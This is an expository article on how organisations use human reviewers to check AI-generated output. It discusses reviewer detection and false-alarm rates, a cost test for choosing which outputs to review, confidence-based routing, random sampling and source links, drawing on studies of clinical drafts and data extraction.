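# Human review of AI-generated output before others rely on it

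## What a reviewer of AI output does

In human review of AI output, a person called the reviewer checks what an AI system has produced before anyone else relies on it. Organisations use this for letters, translations, figures taken from documents, sorted cases, computer code and suggested decisions. The reviewer treats the output as a proposal and can accept it, edit it, reject it, or pass it on to someone better placed to judge.

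Replies to patients' messages are a well-documented case. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, turned on a feature in its records software that drafted replies to patients, usually within a minute of a message arriving. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the drafts beside what the doctors sent. One patient had written about a knee and an elbow. The 103-word draft welcomed the knee's recovery, mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, and offered another appointment. The doctor kept the first sentence about the knee and cut the reply to 59 words. The doctor wrote that X-rays would probably show little without a fall or a blow, and that a proper examination should come first.

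The doctor objected to the plan in that draft, although the draft contained nothing plainly false. Tai-Seale and colleagues considered clinical advice to be outside the draft's purpose. The screen had offered two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", so the doctor could reject the whole text with one click. The draft ended with a line naming a person who had reviewed and edited the message. The software added that line by default, before any review had happened.

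Much official guidance on AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, treats their output as having no standing until a clinician has reviewed it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, quotes an Ontario rule that generated health information must be "reviewed for accuracy" before it enters the record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians preferred drafts from two newer, hospital-managed systems to the records vendor's, but occasional concerns about the clinical advice remained, and the paper still concludes that a person must review each reply.

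### Four kinds of output

What counts as an error depends on what the system has produced. In generated text, an error may be a false statement, a missing one, or a true one that does not suit the reader. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from AI drafts. The draft answer to whether a needle goes into the eye was no, and one doctor changed it to yes because surgeons use needles for some steps. A reviewer can settle a point like that from medical knowledge, and can settle others from the source material, meaning the records or data the system used to produce its output. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, as *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out.

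A draft can differ from what the reviewer would have written and still be right. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with expert clinicians' replies and counted what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the expert's reply. Drafts from three small models with no special adaptation covered about a quarter of the experts' content, and the clinician would have kept only 7% of the draft. But the same drafts covered about three quarters of the experts' themes, such as reassurance, questions about symptoms or plans for a test. Seegmiller and colleagues also collected three experts' replies to each of 40 messages, because competent clinicians write different replies and a single one is an unreliable standard.

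An analysis is a claim that something follows from data. Examples are a trend in sales figures and the statement that a patient's iron levels look normal, which is one of the sample sentences from Seegmiller and colleagues. Such a claim is wrong if the input is wrong, if the method does not fit the question, or if the conclusion goes further than the result. To check the iron levels, the reviewer needs the laboratory report and the normal range. An error in a total is hard to see from the total alone, so for a larger analysis the reviewer has to go back to the data and redo at least part of the calculation.

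AI output often combines classification and recommendation. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that reads a student's message, assigns it a category and a priority, drafts a response and suggests which service should deal with it. The category is a classification, and it is wrong if the message does not meet the category's definition. The reviewer can check this by comparing the message with the written definition, if there is one. If the definition is vague, two careful reviewers can disagree and have no way to tell which of them is wrong.

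The suggested service is a recommendation, and no document contains the right answer. A recommendation depends on a forecast and on what people want to achieve, so the reviewer must compare it with the facts of the case, any rule that applies, and the alternatives the system left out. Even then, people may disagree about the standard. A doctor in the cataract study said that some surgeons ask patients back the day after surgery and others a week later, but that the hospital would want every doctor to give the same answer. A draft with the hospital's date would follow the guideline but conflict with some surgeons' practice. An organisation has to choose between those standards before it can count anyone's errors.

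### Where the role begins and ends

People were checking work before others used it long before generative AI. Newspaper editors read reporters' copy before it goes to print, and survey organisations that use software to sort free-text answers into categories have had human coders check the results. The most similar practice is post-editing, in which people correct machine translations. An international standard, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), sets requirements for full human post-editing and for the competence of post-editors, though ISO has since marked it for revision. *Understanding ISO 18587* (Crossley) explains that translation companies can be certified against the standard. Post-editors can compare a translation with the complete original sentence by sentence, whereas many reviewers of AI output have no complete original to check against.

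The phrase "human in the loop" also covers jobs other than reviewing finished output. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions decides whether it may take a step such as making a payment or deleting a file. Someone who monitors a running system has to notice trouble and intervene as it happens. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* distinguishes this monitoring from review. It requires a qualified person to review high-risk advice before it reaches the individual who might rely on it. It also requires that a qualified person be able to observe the operation of equipment that could do physical harm and stop it at any time.

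Audits and appeals are useful, but neither replaces a check before use. An auditor who examines a sample of last month's replies to patients can improve next month's, but the patients have already read the ones in the sample. An appeal starts even later, when a person affected by a decision contests it.

### Four conditions for a real review

Appointing a reviewer does not guarantee that output gets reviewed. In the Kent example, a member of staff sees a summary and three options (approve, edit or refer), perhaps with dozens of cases waiting. Whether clicking "approve" reflects a judgement depends first on the evidence available to the reviewer. Someone who has only the summary can tell whether it reads well, but little else. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that reviewers have access to whatever they need to verify an output, including easy access to the original notes if the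 system summarises notes.

The reviewer also needs the competence to use that evidence. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field, and a licence where the law requires one. OpenAI adds that the reviewer should be aware of the system's limitations. In the cataract study, one draft prescribed six hours of fasting before surgery. A doctor flagged this as inaccurate because surgeons usually operate on cataracts under local anaesthesia, for which two hours is enough. Six hours would have seemed a sensible precaution to someone outside the specialty.

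Reviewing drafts also takes time. At San Diego, doctors with access to drafts spent a median of about half a minute between opening a message and starting a reply, and roughly another minute on the reply. Access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time, no measurable change in writing time, and replies that were 17.9% longer. The review *For the record* cites a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted clinical note in simulation. Unneeded drafts also take up attention. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used the drafts only 19.4% of the time, and the system produced drafts even for the 80% of messages that received no response.

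Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to reject the output. Without it, expertise, access to the full record and enough time are of little use. Anthropic requires that the reviewer be able to change the recommendation, and some laws impose comparable duties. Formal permission alone is not enough. The Kent article argues that a workflow encourages approval if approving takes one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

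### Missed errors and needless changes

A reviewer can miss an error by accepting a wrong output, or make a needless change by rejecting a correct output or making it worse. Some studies call these mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has figures that illustrate the counting, although the checker was a language model. Chen and colleagues gave the model AI-drafted replies to Stanford patients, along with up to five similar messages that clinicians had answered. It looked for errors in five areas, including clinical reasoning and privacy. A physician then examined 100 of the drafts, and the physician's assessment served as the standard. With one judgement for each area of each draft, that makes 500 judgements.

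| | Physician found an error | Physician found no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flagged an error** | Caught error: 47 | False alarm: 32 |
| **Checker flagged nothing** | Missed error: 26 | Correctly passed: 395 |

The checker caught 47 of the 73 wrong outputs, a detection rate of 64%. It marked 32 of the 427 correct outputs as wrong, a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. For a human reviewer, the top right cell would hold the needless changes. A reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything, or a perfect false-alarm rate by accepting everything.

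Overall accuracy can make a checker look better than it is. The checker was right in 442 of 500 judgements (88%), but one that never flagged anything would have been right in 427 (85%). Because errors were fairly rare, 32 of the 79 alarms (about 40%) were false, even though the false-alarm rate was low. The table also doesn't show that a single edit can fix one error and introduce another, as when a doctor corrects a dose but deletes a useful warning.

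Two tendencies make reviewers more likely to miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first suggested answer when making a later judgement, whether the suggestion came from a computer or a colleague.

The eye doctors in the cataract study described something close to both. When they could edit drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before taking a head bath, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking". These accounts are the recollections of nine people, however, and other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and less harmful than those written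 from scratch. Leaving a tolerable draft alone may often be reasonable. Controlled experiments have tested more directly how often reviewers miss real errors.

There is some field evidence of which errors those are. Chen and colleagues ran their checker on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. Clinicians evidently avoided many bad drafts, especially ones with another patient's data or an incomplete answer. Subtle omissions, such as failing to refer a case for more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts than in the discarded ones. But the used drafts contained only 36 flagged errors, and the checker missed many errors.

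### How ordinary users check

Most people who check AI output do so for themselves rather than as reviewers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, three quarters said they check results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

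It is harder to tell from the answers how thorough the checks are. A quarter of those who answered mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website. Others read it through for tone or grammar, or asked someone who knew the subject. People probably also overstate their checking somewhat, because it is seen as a good habit.

Respondents repeatedly cited responsibility to other people as a reason to check, mentioning clients, company rules and the embarrassment of passing on a mistake. Those who did not check said that their uses were trivial, that they had come to trust the system, or that checking defeated the purpose. One was using AI "to be quick and that's an extra step".

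Eleven percent of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit misses errors that look plausible. A general warning may not help much either. When respondents marked up sample notices, they reacted far better to an instruction to verify the results than to a reminder that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted to know how to verify them.

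## Choosing which outputs a person must review

People who check only what looks suspicious miss plausible errors, so an organisation needs to decide in advance which outputs go to a reviewer. It can have someone review everything, the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm, those to which the AI system assigns the lowest confidence, or a random sample. Before comparing these policies, it helps to work out what a review achieves and what resources it requires.

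### What a review buys

Suppose a system produces N outputs, of which a share p are wrong, and the reviewer has a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f. After review there are:

- N·p·(1 − d) missed errors
- N·(1 − p)·f needless changes

If 50 of 1,000 outputs (5%) contain errors, a reviewer with a detection rate of 60% catches 30 and misses 20. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the reviewer also alters about 28 of the 950 good outputs. If every such change introduced an error, about 48 outputs would be wrong after review, compared with 50 before. Most needless changes do less harm than that. An organisation has to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from its own reviewers' work, for instance by placing known mistakes in the queue.

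Now let L be the loss from an error that gets through, c the cost of one review, and h the harm of a needless change. Reviewing an output prevents an expected loss of p·d·L. It costs c, plus an expected harm of (1 − p)·f·h. So review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·h

With L = 200, c = 2 and h = 20, each review in the example prevents a loss of 6.00 and costs 2.57. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even error rate:

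p = (c + f·h) ÷ (d·L + f·h) = 2.6 ÷ 120.6 ≈ 2.2%

If fewer than 2.2% of outputs are wrong, letting the errors through is cheaper than reviewing the outputs. At an error rate of 1%, for example, a review costs 2.59 and prevents an average loss of 1.20.

Manufacturers have used a simpler version of this test. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, restates a rule that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. Under this rule, a manufacturer inspects every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of accepting a defective part. With the numbers above, Deming's break-even rate is 1%, because his rule assumes that the inspector is always right. An older letter in the journal *Operations Research*, *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, had already proposed a rule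 that accounts for the chance that an inspector misses a defect. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the break-even rate in the example rises from 2.2% to 4.3%.

The test also gives the same result for all outputs with the same error rate and stakes, so the organisation should review either all of them or none. Selective review is worthwhile only if the organisation can tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong or which errors would do more harm.

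### Reviewing everything

If someone reviews every output, nobody has to predict where the errors are, and the organisation learns about errors of every kind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that sends only some of its cases to experts. That system gets no feedback on the answers it lets through, and feedback on the answers experts review arrives only after a delay. Full review suits a modest volume of work in which any error could be serious, such as the replies to patients in San Diego.

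The policy fails when reviewers have too much to read. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, teaching material for software developers, warns that reviewing is tiring and that tired people judge badly. In the formula, that means d falls as N rises. If a heavier load halves the detection rate to 30%, reviewers miss 35 of the 50 errors instead of 20, and the organisation may not notice because someone has still approved every output.

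Full review also becomes less useful as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1%, the same reviewer would catch 6 errors in 1,000 outputs and make about 30 needless changes.

### Reviewing by stakes

An organisation can instead reserve review for the outputs where an error matters most. Aalto University suggests asking how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, whether the action is reversible, whether the task needs expert judgement or accountability, and whether the output affects a person's rights, safety or important opportunities. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice in *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities* and also suggests review where the quality of an output is hard to judge.

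Most of these questions concern L, the cost of an error. If an error costs 2,000 instead of 200, the break-even error rate falls from 2.2% to 0.2%. If it costs 20, the rate rises to about 21%. An organisation could therefore leave internal notes unreviewed at an error rate that nobody would accept in medication instructions. Staff can write down and explain a rule based on L, and the rule doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of its own accuracy.

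Review rules usually apply to categories of output, and a low-stakes category can contain a high-stakes case. In the University of Kent's example of a system that sorts students' messages, a question about a library fine might end with a remark that the student does not feel safe at home. If the AI also assigns the categories, misclassifying that message as low-stakes removes the review that would have caught the error.

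Stakes are also only part of what makes a review worth doing. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each output by multiplying the chance of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested the score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They had made half of the answers wrong on purpose, and there was capacity to review 144. Ranking by the full score and ranking by the chance of error alone both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is close to the minimum possible with 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers. However, the full score selected about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with 43 for the simpler ranking.

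However, in the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, the full score selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, and it left more severity-weighted error than the simpler ranking did. The test was a simulation without human reviewers, and it gave no credit for rejecting an answer that nobody could correct. Where a reviewer can reject an output with little effort, ease of correction should count for less.

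### Reviewing where the system is unsure

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output. An organisation can accept outputs above some threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. In a test on financial questions, *Pinocchio* (2026) found that the least confident half of the outputs contained 83% of the errors. A random half would contain about 50%, so reviewers with limited time can catch many more errors by checking the least confident outputs.

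How well a system's confidence shows which outputs need review depends on the system. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. In the half of the cases used for setting thresholds, the systems were wrong 24% to 34% of the time. Even in the half of the answers each system was most confident about, 16% to 26% were wrong.

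Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a target of 76% with statistical confidence, 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases needed review, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Overall reliability is the share of cases accepted without review times their accuracy, plus the share reviewed times the reviewers' success rate. For Sonnet 5 that is about 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 86%. The 0.90 is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases sent for review may be the harder ones.

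Confident errors are the main weakness of reviewing only low-confidence outputs, because the system that made the mistake also produces the confidence score. In the *Pinocchio* test, 7% to 12% of errors were in the most confident tier, which would skip review. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, and 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions came with the highest confidence score. Predicting refusals is an unusual task, so the figure may not apply to ordinary drafting. Reading a model's internal states can help. With capacity to review 20% of financial answers, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) caught more errors this way than by asking the models whether their answers were true. The gain was 7.5 percentage points for one small model and 12 points for another. This method requires access to the model's internals, which many organisations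 don't have.

Another remedy is to recalibrate the scores so that they match how often the system is right, though this usually means more review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tried to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 1,000 cases. An untuned procedure sent 72.1% of the would-be errors to a person, while a recalibrated one with stricter limits sent 96.3%. Wrong decisions that escaped review fell from 3.8% of all cases to 0.5%. But Saka's figures imply that the recalibrated procedure decided only about 16% of the cases without a person, down from about 27%.

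Human review can be limited to parts of an output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), for example, divides the peer review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and selects only some of them for human judgement.

### An experiment in dividing the work

If an AI's confidence is reliable, an organisation might let it decide without human review when it is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accurate judgements improved their chance of winning another $20. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its predictions, so that about 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true.

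In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's prediction. When the prediction was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added something the AI lacked. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it, because they overrode the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

The researchers used these results to design policies and predict the accuracy of each. In September 2024 they tested five policies on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy.

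| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three broad predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
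| People decide everything | No individual prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between the AI and people scored 1.6 percentage points higher than that, and 2.6 points higher than having people decide every case with the AI's help. For the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's prediction made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to whichever of the two, AI or person, was better at it.

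People also made less effort when they saw confident predictions. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put its probability of being true at 100% than when it put it at 50%. Some of that gap may be because the AI tends to be confident about easier statements. The second stage allows a fairer comparison because it included people who saw no individual prediction. Compared with showing none, showing a prediction above 75% cut the time by about 7 seconds per statement, while showing one between 25% and 75% cut it by about 1 second. So the reviewer's detection rate in the cost test can fall for the outputs that look safest.

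The lost effort reduced accuracy only modestly. Overconfidence reduced it more. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgement would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. They note that an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so professionals may err differently from these amateurs.

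The researchers then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people behaved as they had in 2024. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided everything with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These results count every error equally and concern true-or-false questions that people answered in under a minute. They are a weak guide to work in which a specialist checks a long draft against records, or in which one kind of error is far worse than another.

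### Reviewing a random sample

A random sample catches few errors. If the reviewer from the first example checks 100 of the 1,000 outputs, the sample will contain about 5 errors. The reviewer will catch about 3 of them, leaving about 47 in the full set. Random review is still useful because it provides evidence about the outputs that nobody else checks.

In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two AI models match payment records to merchants. They accepted an answer when both models agreed and set the other cases aside for review. The models agreed on 1,633 of 2,000 records, but 51 of the agreed answers were wrong. In 46 of those, both models reported no match although there was one. These errors persisted even when the researchers removed the confidence threshold. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would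 miss all of these errors, so someone also has to check a sample of the accepted answers.

German tax law combines several policies for choosing which returns officials must review. Since 2017 the tax authorities have been able to assess returns fully automatically, and *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that officials must check by hand the cases that the software identifies as risky. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, which appears in English in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, also requires the authorities to select enough cases at random for a full review, let officials pick cases themselves, and regularly examine whether the system works as intended. Random selection can reveal a kind of evasion that the software has never flagged, and it means that even a taxpayer who guessed the software's rules could not be certain of avoiding review.

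Sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing a wrong one. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with 3 defective parts in its last million. Without inspection, the next 1,000 parts have a 99.6% chance of having no defects. To raise that to 99.9%, the customer would have to inspect 760 of them.

### What the cost test leaves out

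The test uses an average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that costs a million. Such errors add 100 to the expected loss per output, ten times what all the ordinary errors in the example add. Yet a team that examined 1,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such error, and would probably leave it out of L. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation set a separate limit on the chance of a specified severe event, though the organisation has to think of the event in advance. A review policy must meet this limit however low its average cost.

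The test also treats each error as unrelated to the others. AI systems often repeat a mistake, for example when a faulty instruction puts the wrong deadline in every letter of a certain type. Catching the first error is then worth far more than L, because staff can correct the instruction and every letter it affected. Random review is a good way to find such faults. If 5% of outputs share a fault and the reviewer notices it 60% of the time, 100 random reviews have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Reviewing more outputs will not help, however, if the reviewer never recognises the fault.

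Finally, some losses have no defensible price. Baudin notes that even a manufacturer struggles to put a figure on the damage a defective part does to its reputation. A wrongly refused benefit or an unfair accusation is even harder to price. A low average loss does not justify the harm to the person who suffers it, and some laws require human review of certain decisions whatever it costs. The German tax code requires officials to consider cost-effectiveness when they use automated screening, but they must still provide random selection and the other safeguards as a minimum, even if doing so is less cost-effective.

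## Showing the source material beside the output

Sending the right outputs to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer cannot tell which of them are wrong. For example, a Scottish project put out carrion for predators to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse. An AI system correctly extracted from a news article that the feeding cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. Researchers also asked for a plausible wrong answer and got the claim that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%. Both answers sound like the finding of a real study.

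A reviewer who has the article can find the one sentence that shows which answer to accept, instead of having to guess. In the cost test, that raises the detection rate d. Putting the article on the same screen also lowers the review cost c, because the reviewer spends less time looking for evidence. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use AI to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force. One record runs to 35 pages, and the project covers more than 3,500 cases. The journalists often read the whole document to be sure of a name. An engineer's keyword search made this seven times faster, but it missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

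A source link connects one statement in the output to the exact passage, table cell or moment in a recording that should support it, so that the reviewer does not have to search the source.

### How much to show, and when

The screen can show the whole source document or only selected passages. The whole document includes any evidence against the output, but the reviewer has to find it. Passages are quicker to read, but the software that selects them may leave out the one that matters.

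Links also vary in precision. A link to a whole document leaves the reviewer to search it. A link from each sentence to a passage removes most of that work, but one sentence can make several claims. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that put the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited testimony contained the $10 million figure but did not specify life insurance. A reviewer who checks only the figure will miss the problem. Separate links for the amount and the type of policy would expose it, but would also put more items on the screen.

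The source can be visible all the time or appear when the reviewer clicks. Showing it all the time takes up space and can interrupt reading. Hiding it keeps the text clean, but a busy reviewer may never open it. As a compromise, a side panel can show the source passage for whichever sentence the reviewer selects, without a further click. If the output is a single number, there is usually room to show the evidence permanently.

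### How links are made and how they fail

An AI system can cite its sources as it writes by attaching the numbers of the relevant source sentences to each statement. *GenProve* (2026), a study of this method, describes how some statements get no link even though the source supports them, while others get a correctly formatted link to a sentence that is on topic but lacks the evidence. The presence of a link is therefore weak evidence that the source supports a statement. The second error can mislead a reviewer because the link looks like support, whereas a missing link at least prompts a search.

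Software can also add links after the text is finished. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests this approach on summaries of medical records. The software represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and links every summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the original note. If the similarity score is 0.70 or higher, it classes the summary sentence as "verified".

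That label is too strong, because two sentences can be very similar and still disagree. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a doctor at UC San Diego Health noticed that an AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate when the note described it as severe. Two sentences that differ only in that word would probably score well above 0.70. "Closest passage" would be more accurate. The interface also links each summary sentence to just one source sentence, even if it condenses several.

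Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran tested links more strictly by giving a model only the linked passage, repeating the original question and checking whether the answer stayed the same. They used five sets of 500 questions. Passages that GPT-4o had picked as evidence passed 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the set. Passages chosen by similarity passed 49% to 78% of the time, even when they made up a tenth of the document. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose better.

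The same test can also produce links. The researchers' system, BLIP, divides a document into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance and looks for a small set that still yields the original answer. It then deletes sentences, one at a time or in growing batches, as long as the answer stays the same. In the passage that remains, deleting any one sentence would change the answer. These passages averaged about 3% to 11% of the document, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question.

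An answer can pass the test and still be wrong, because a model that misreads a passage will probably misread it again. But a person who reads the linked passage may see the mistake. The greater danger is that the software cuts context the reviewer needs. If the question is to find the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a passage containing only the 3 gives the right answer, but nobody can check the average from it. In a small user study, one passage detailed the force used and named the "reporting officer" but left unclear whether he had used force or only written the report. Showing the surrounding text, with a way to open the document at that point, reduces this risk.

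The eight people in that study rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. The study did not measure how many wrong answers they caught.

An organisation could have another AI system check the links first, but these checkers struggle with the errors that reviewers most need help finding. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts misused scientific citations into nine types. The eight models it tested made most of their errors on types that depend on understanding the meaning of the text. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models caught easy citation errors but missed harder ones, and that stricter instructions also made them more likely to question valid citations. When a model missed a hard error involving a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search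 can catch that, so software should compare quotations with the source word for word before displaying a link.

### An experiment with three kinds of support

The capercaillie answers come from an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 US adults online and assigned them at random to three groups of 54. Each person checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article included the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

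One group could open and search the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of its field. The third group saw an explanation from an AI model that had read the article. The researchers instructed this model to justify the answer, but for some wrong answers it explained the error instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain its view.

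| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement (correct judgements only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| False-alarm rate (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but acceptance rates differed much more. Since 70% of the answers were correct, a perfect reviewer would have accepted 70% of them, but the people who saw explanations accepted far more.

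The last two rows are approximate figures derived from accuracy and acceptance. With a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

- accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × d
- acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × (1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes f and gives:

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. When the researchers directly compared accuracy on the wrong answers, the explanation group did significantly worse than both of the others. It trailed the paragraph group by 1.78 standard deviations and the full-article group by 1.18, which fits the derived order.

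These rates explain how the groups could be so close in accuracy. Given 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, people who saw explanations would miss about 179 errors, compared with 79 for those with the full article and 58 for those with paragraphs. But they would wrongly reject only about 14 correct answers, compared with 64 for those with the full article and 111 for those with paragraphs. If missing an error does much more harm than making a needless change, as in most of the examples so far, explanations were the worst form of support, even though they were the fastest.

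The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs. People trusted the three kinds of support themselves about equally, but the paragraphs left the reader to judge the answers.

For short facts, such as the location or the technology used, the kind of support made no measurable difference to accuracy. On answers that required people to combine information from across the article, such as a list of threats or the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. The paragraph group accepted fewer of these answers than the full-article group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject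 an answer when the passages are too short to confirm it. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

The participants were members of the public with little stake in the quality of the data, and professionals might check more carefully or be harder to persuade. The wrong answers were invented, and some were far from the truth, such as one that placed the Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A value copied from the wrong row of a table would be harder to notice. The support appeared only after a click, and the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the support or had finished in under 30 seconds. The experiment therefore shows what people do with evidence once they look at it, but in ordinary work some reviewers will skip that click.

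### Whether people act on what they see

More detailed evidence can make people warier without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (*PaperTrail*, 2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot about the papers while editing. For one draft, the chatbot linked sentences in its replies to the original text. For the other, participants used the PaperTrail tool, which splits the replies and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that a reply left out.

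Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they left the drafts largely unchanged. On a measure where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler links, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' confidence in the results did not change measurably, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

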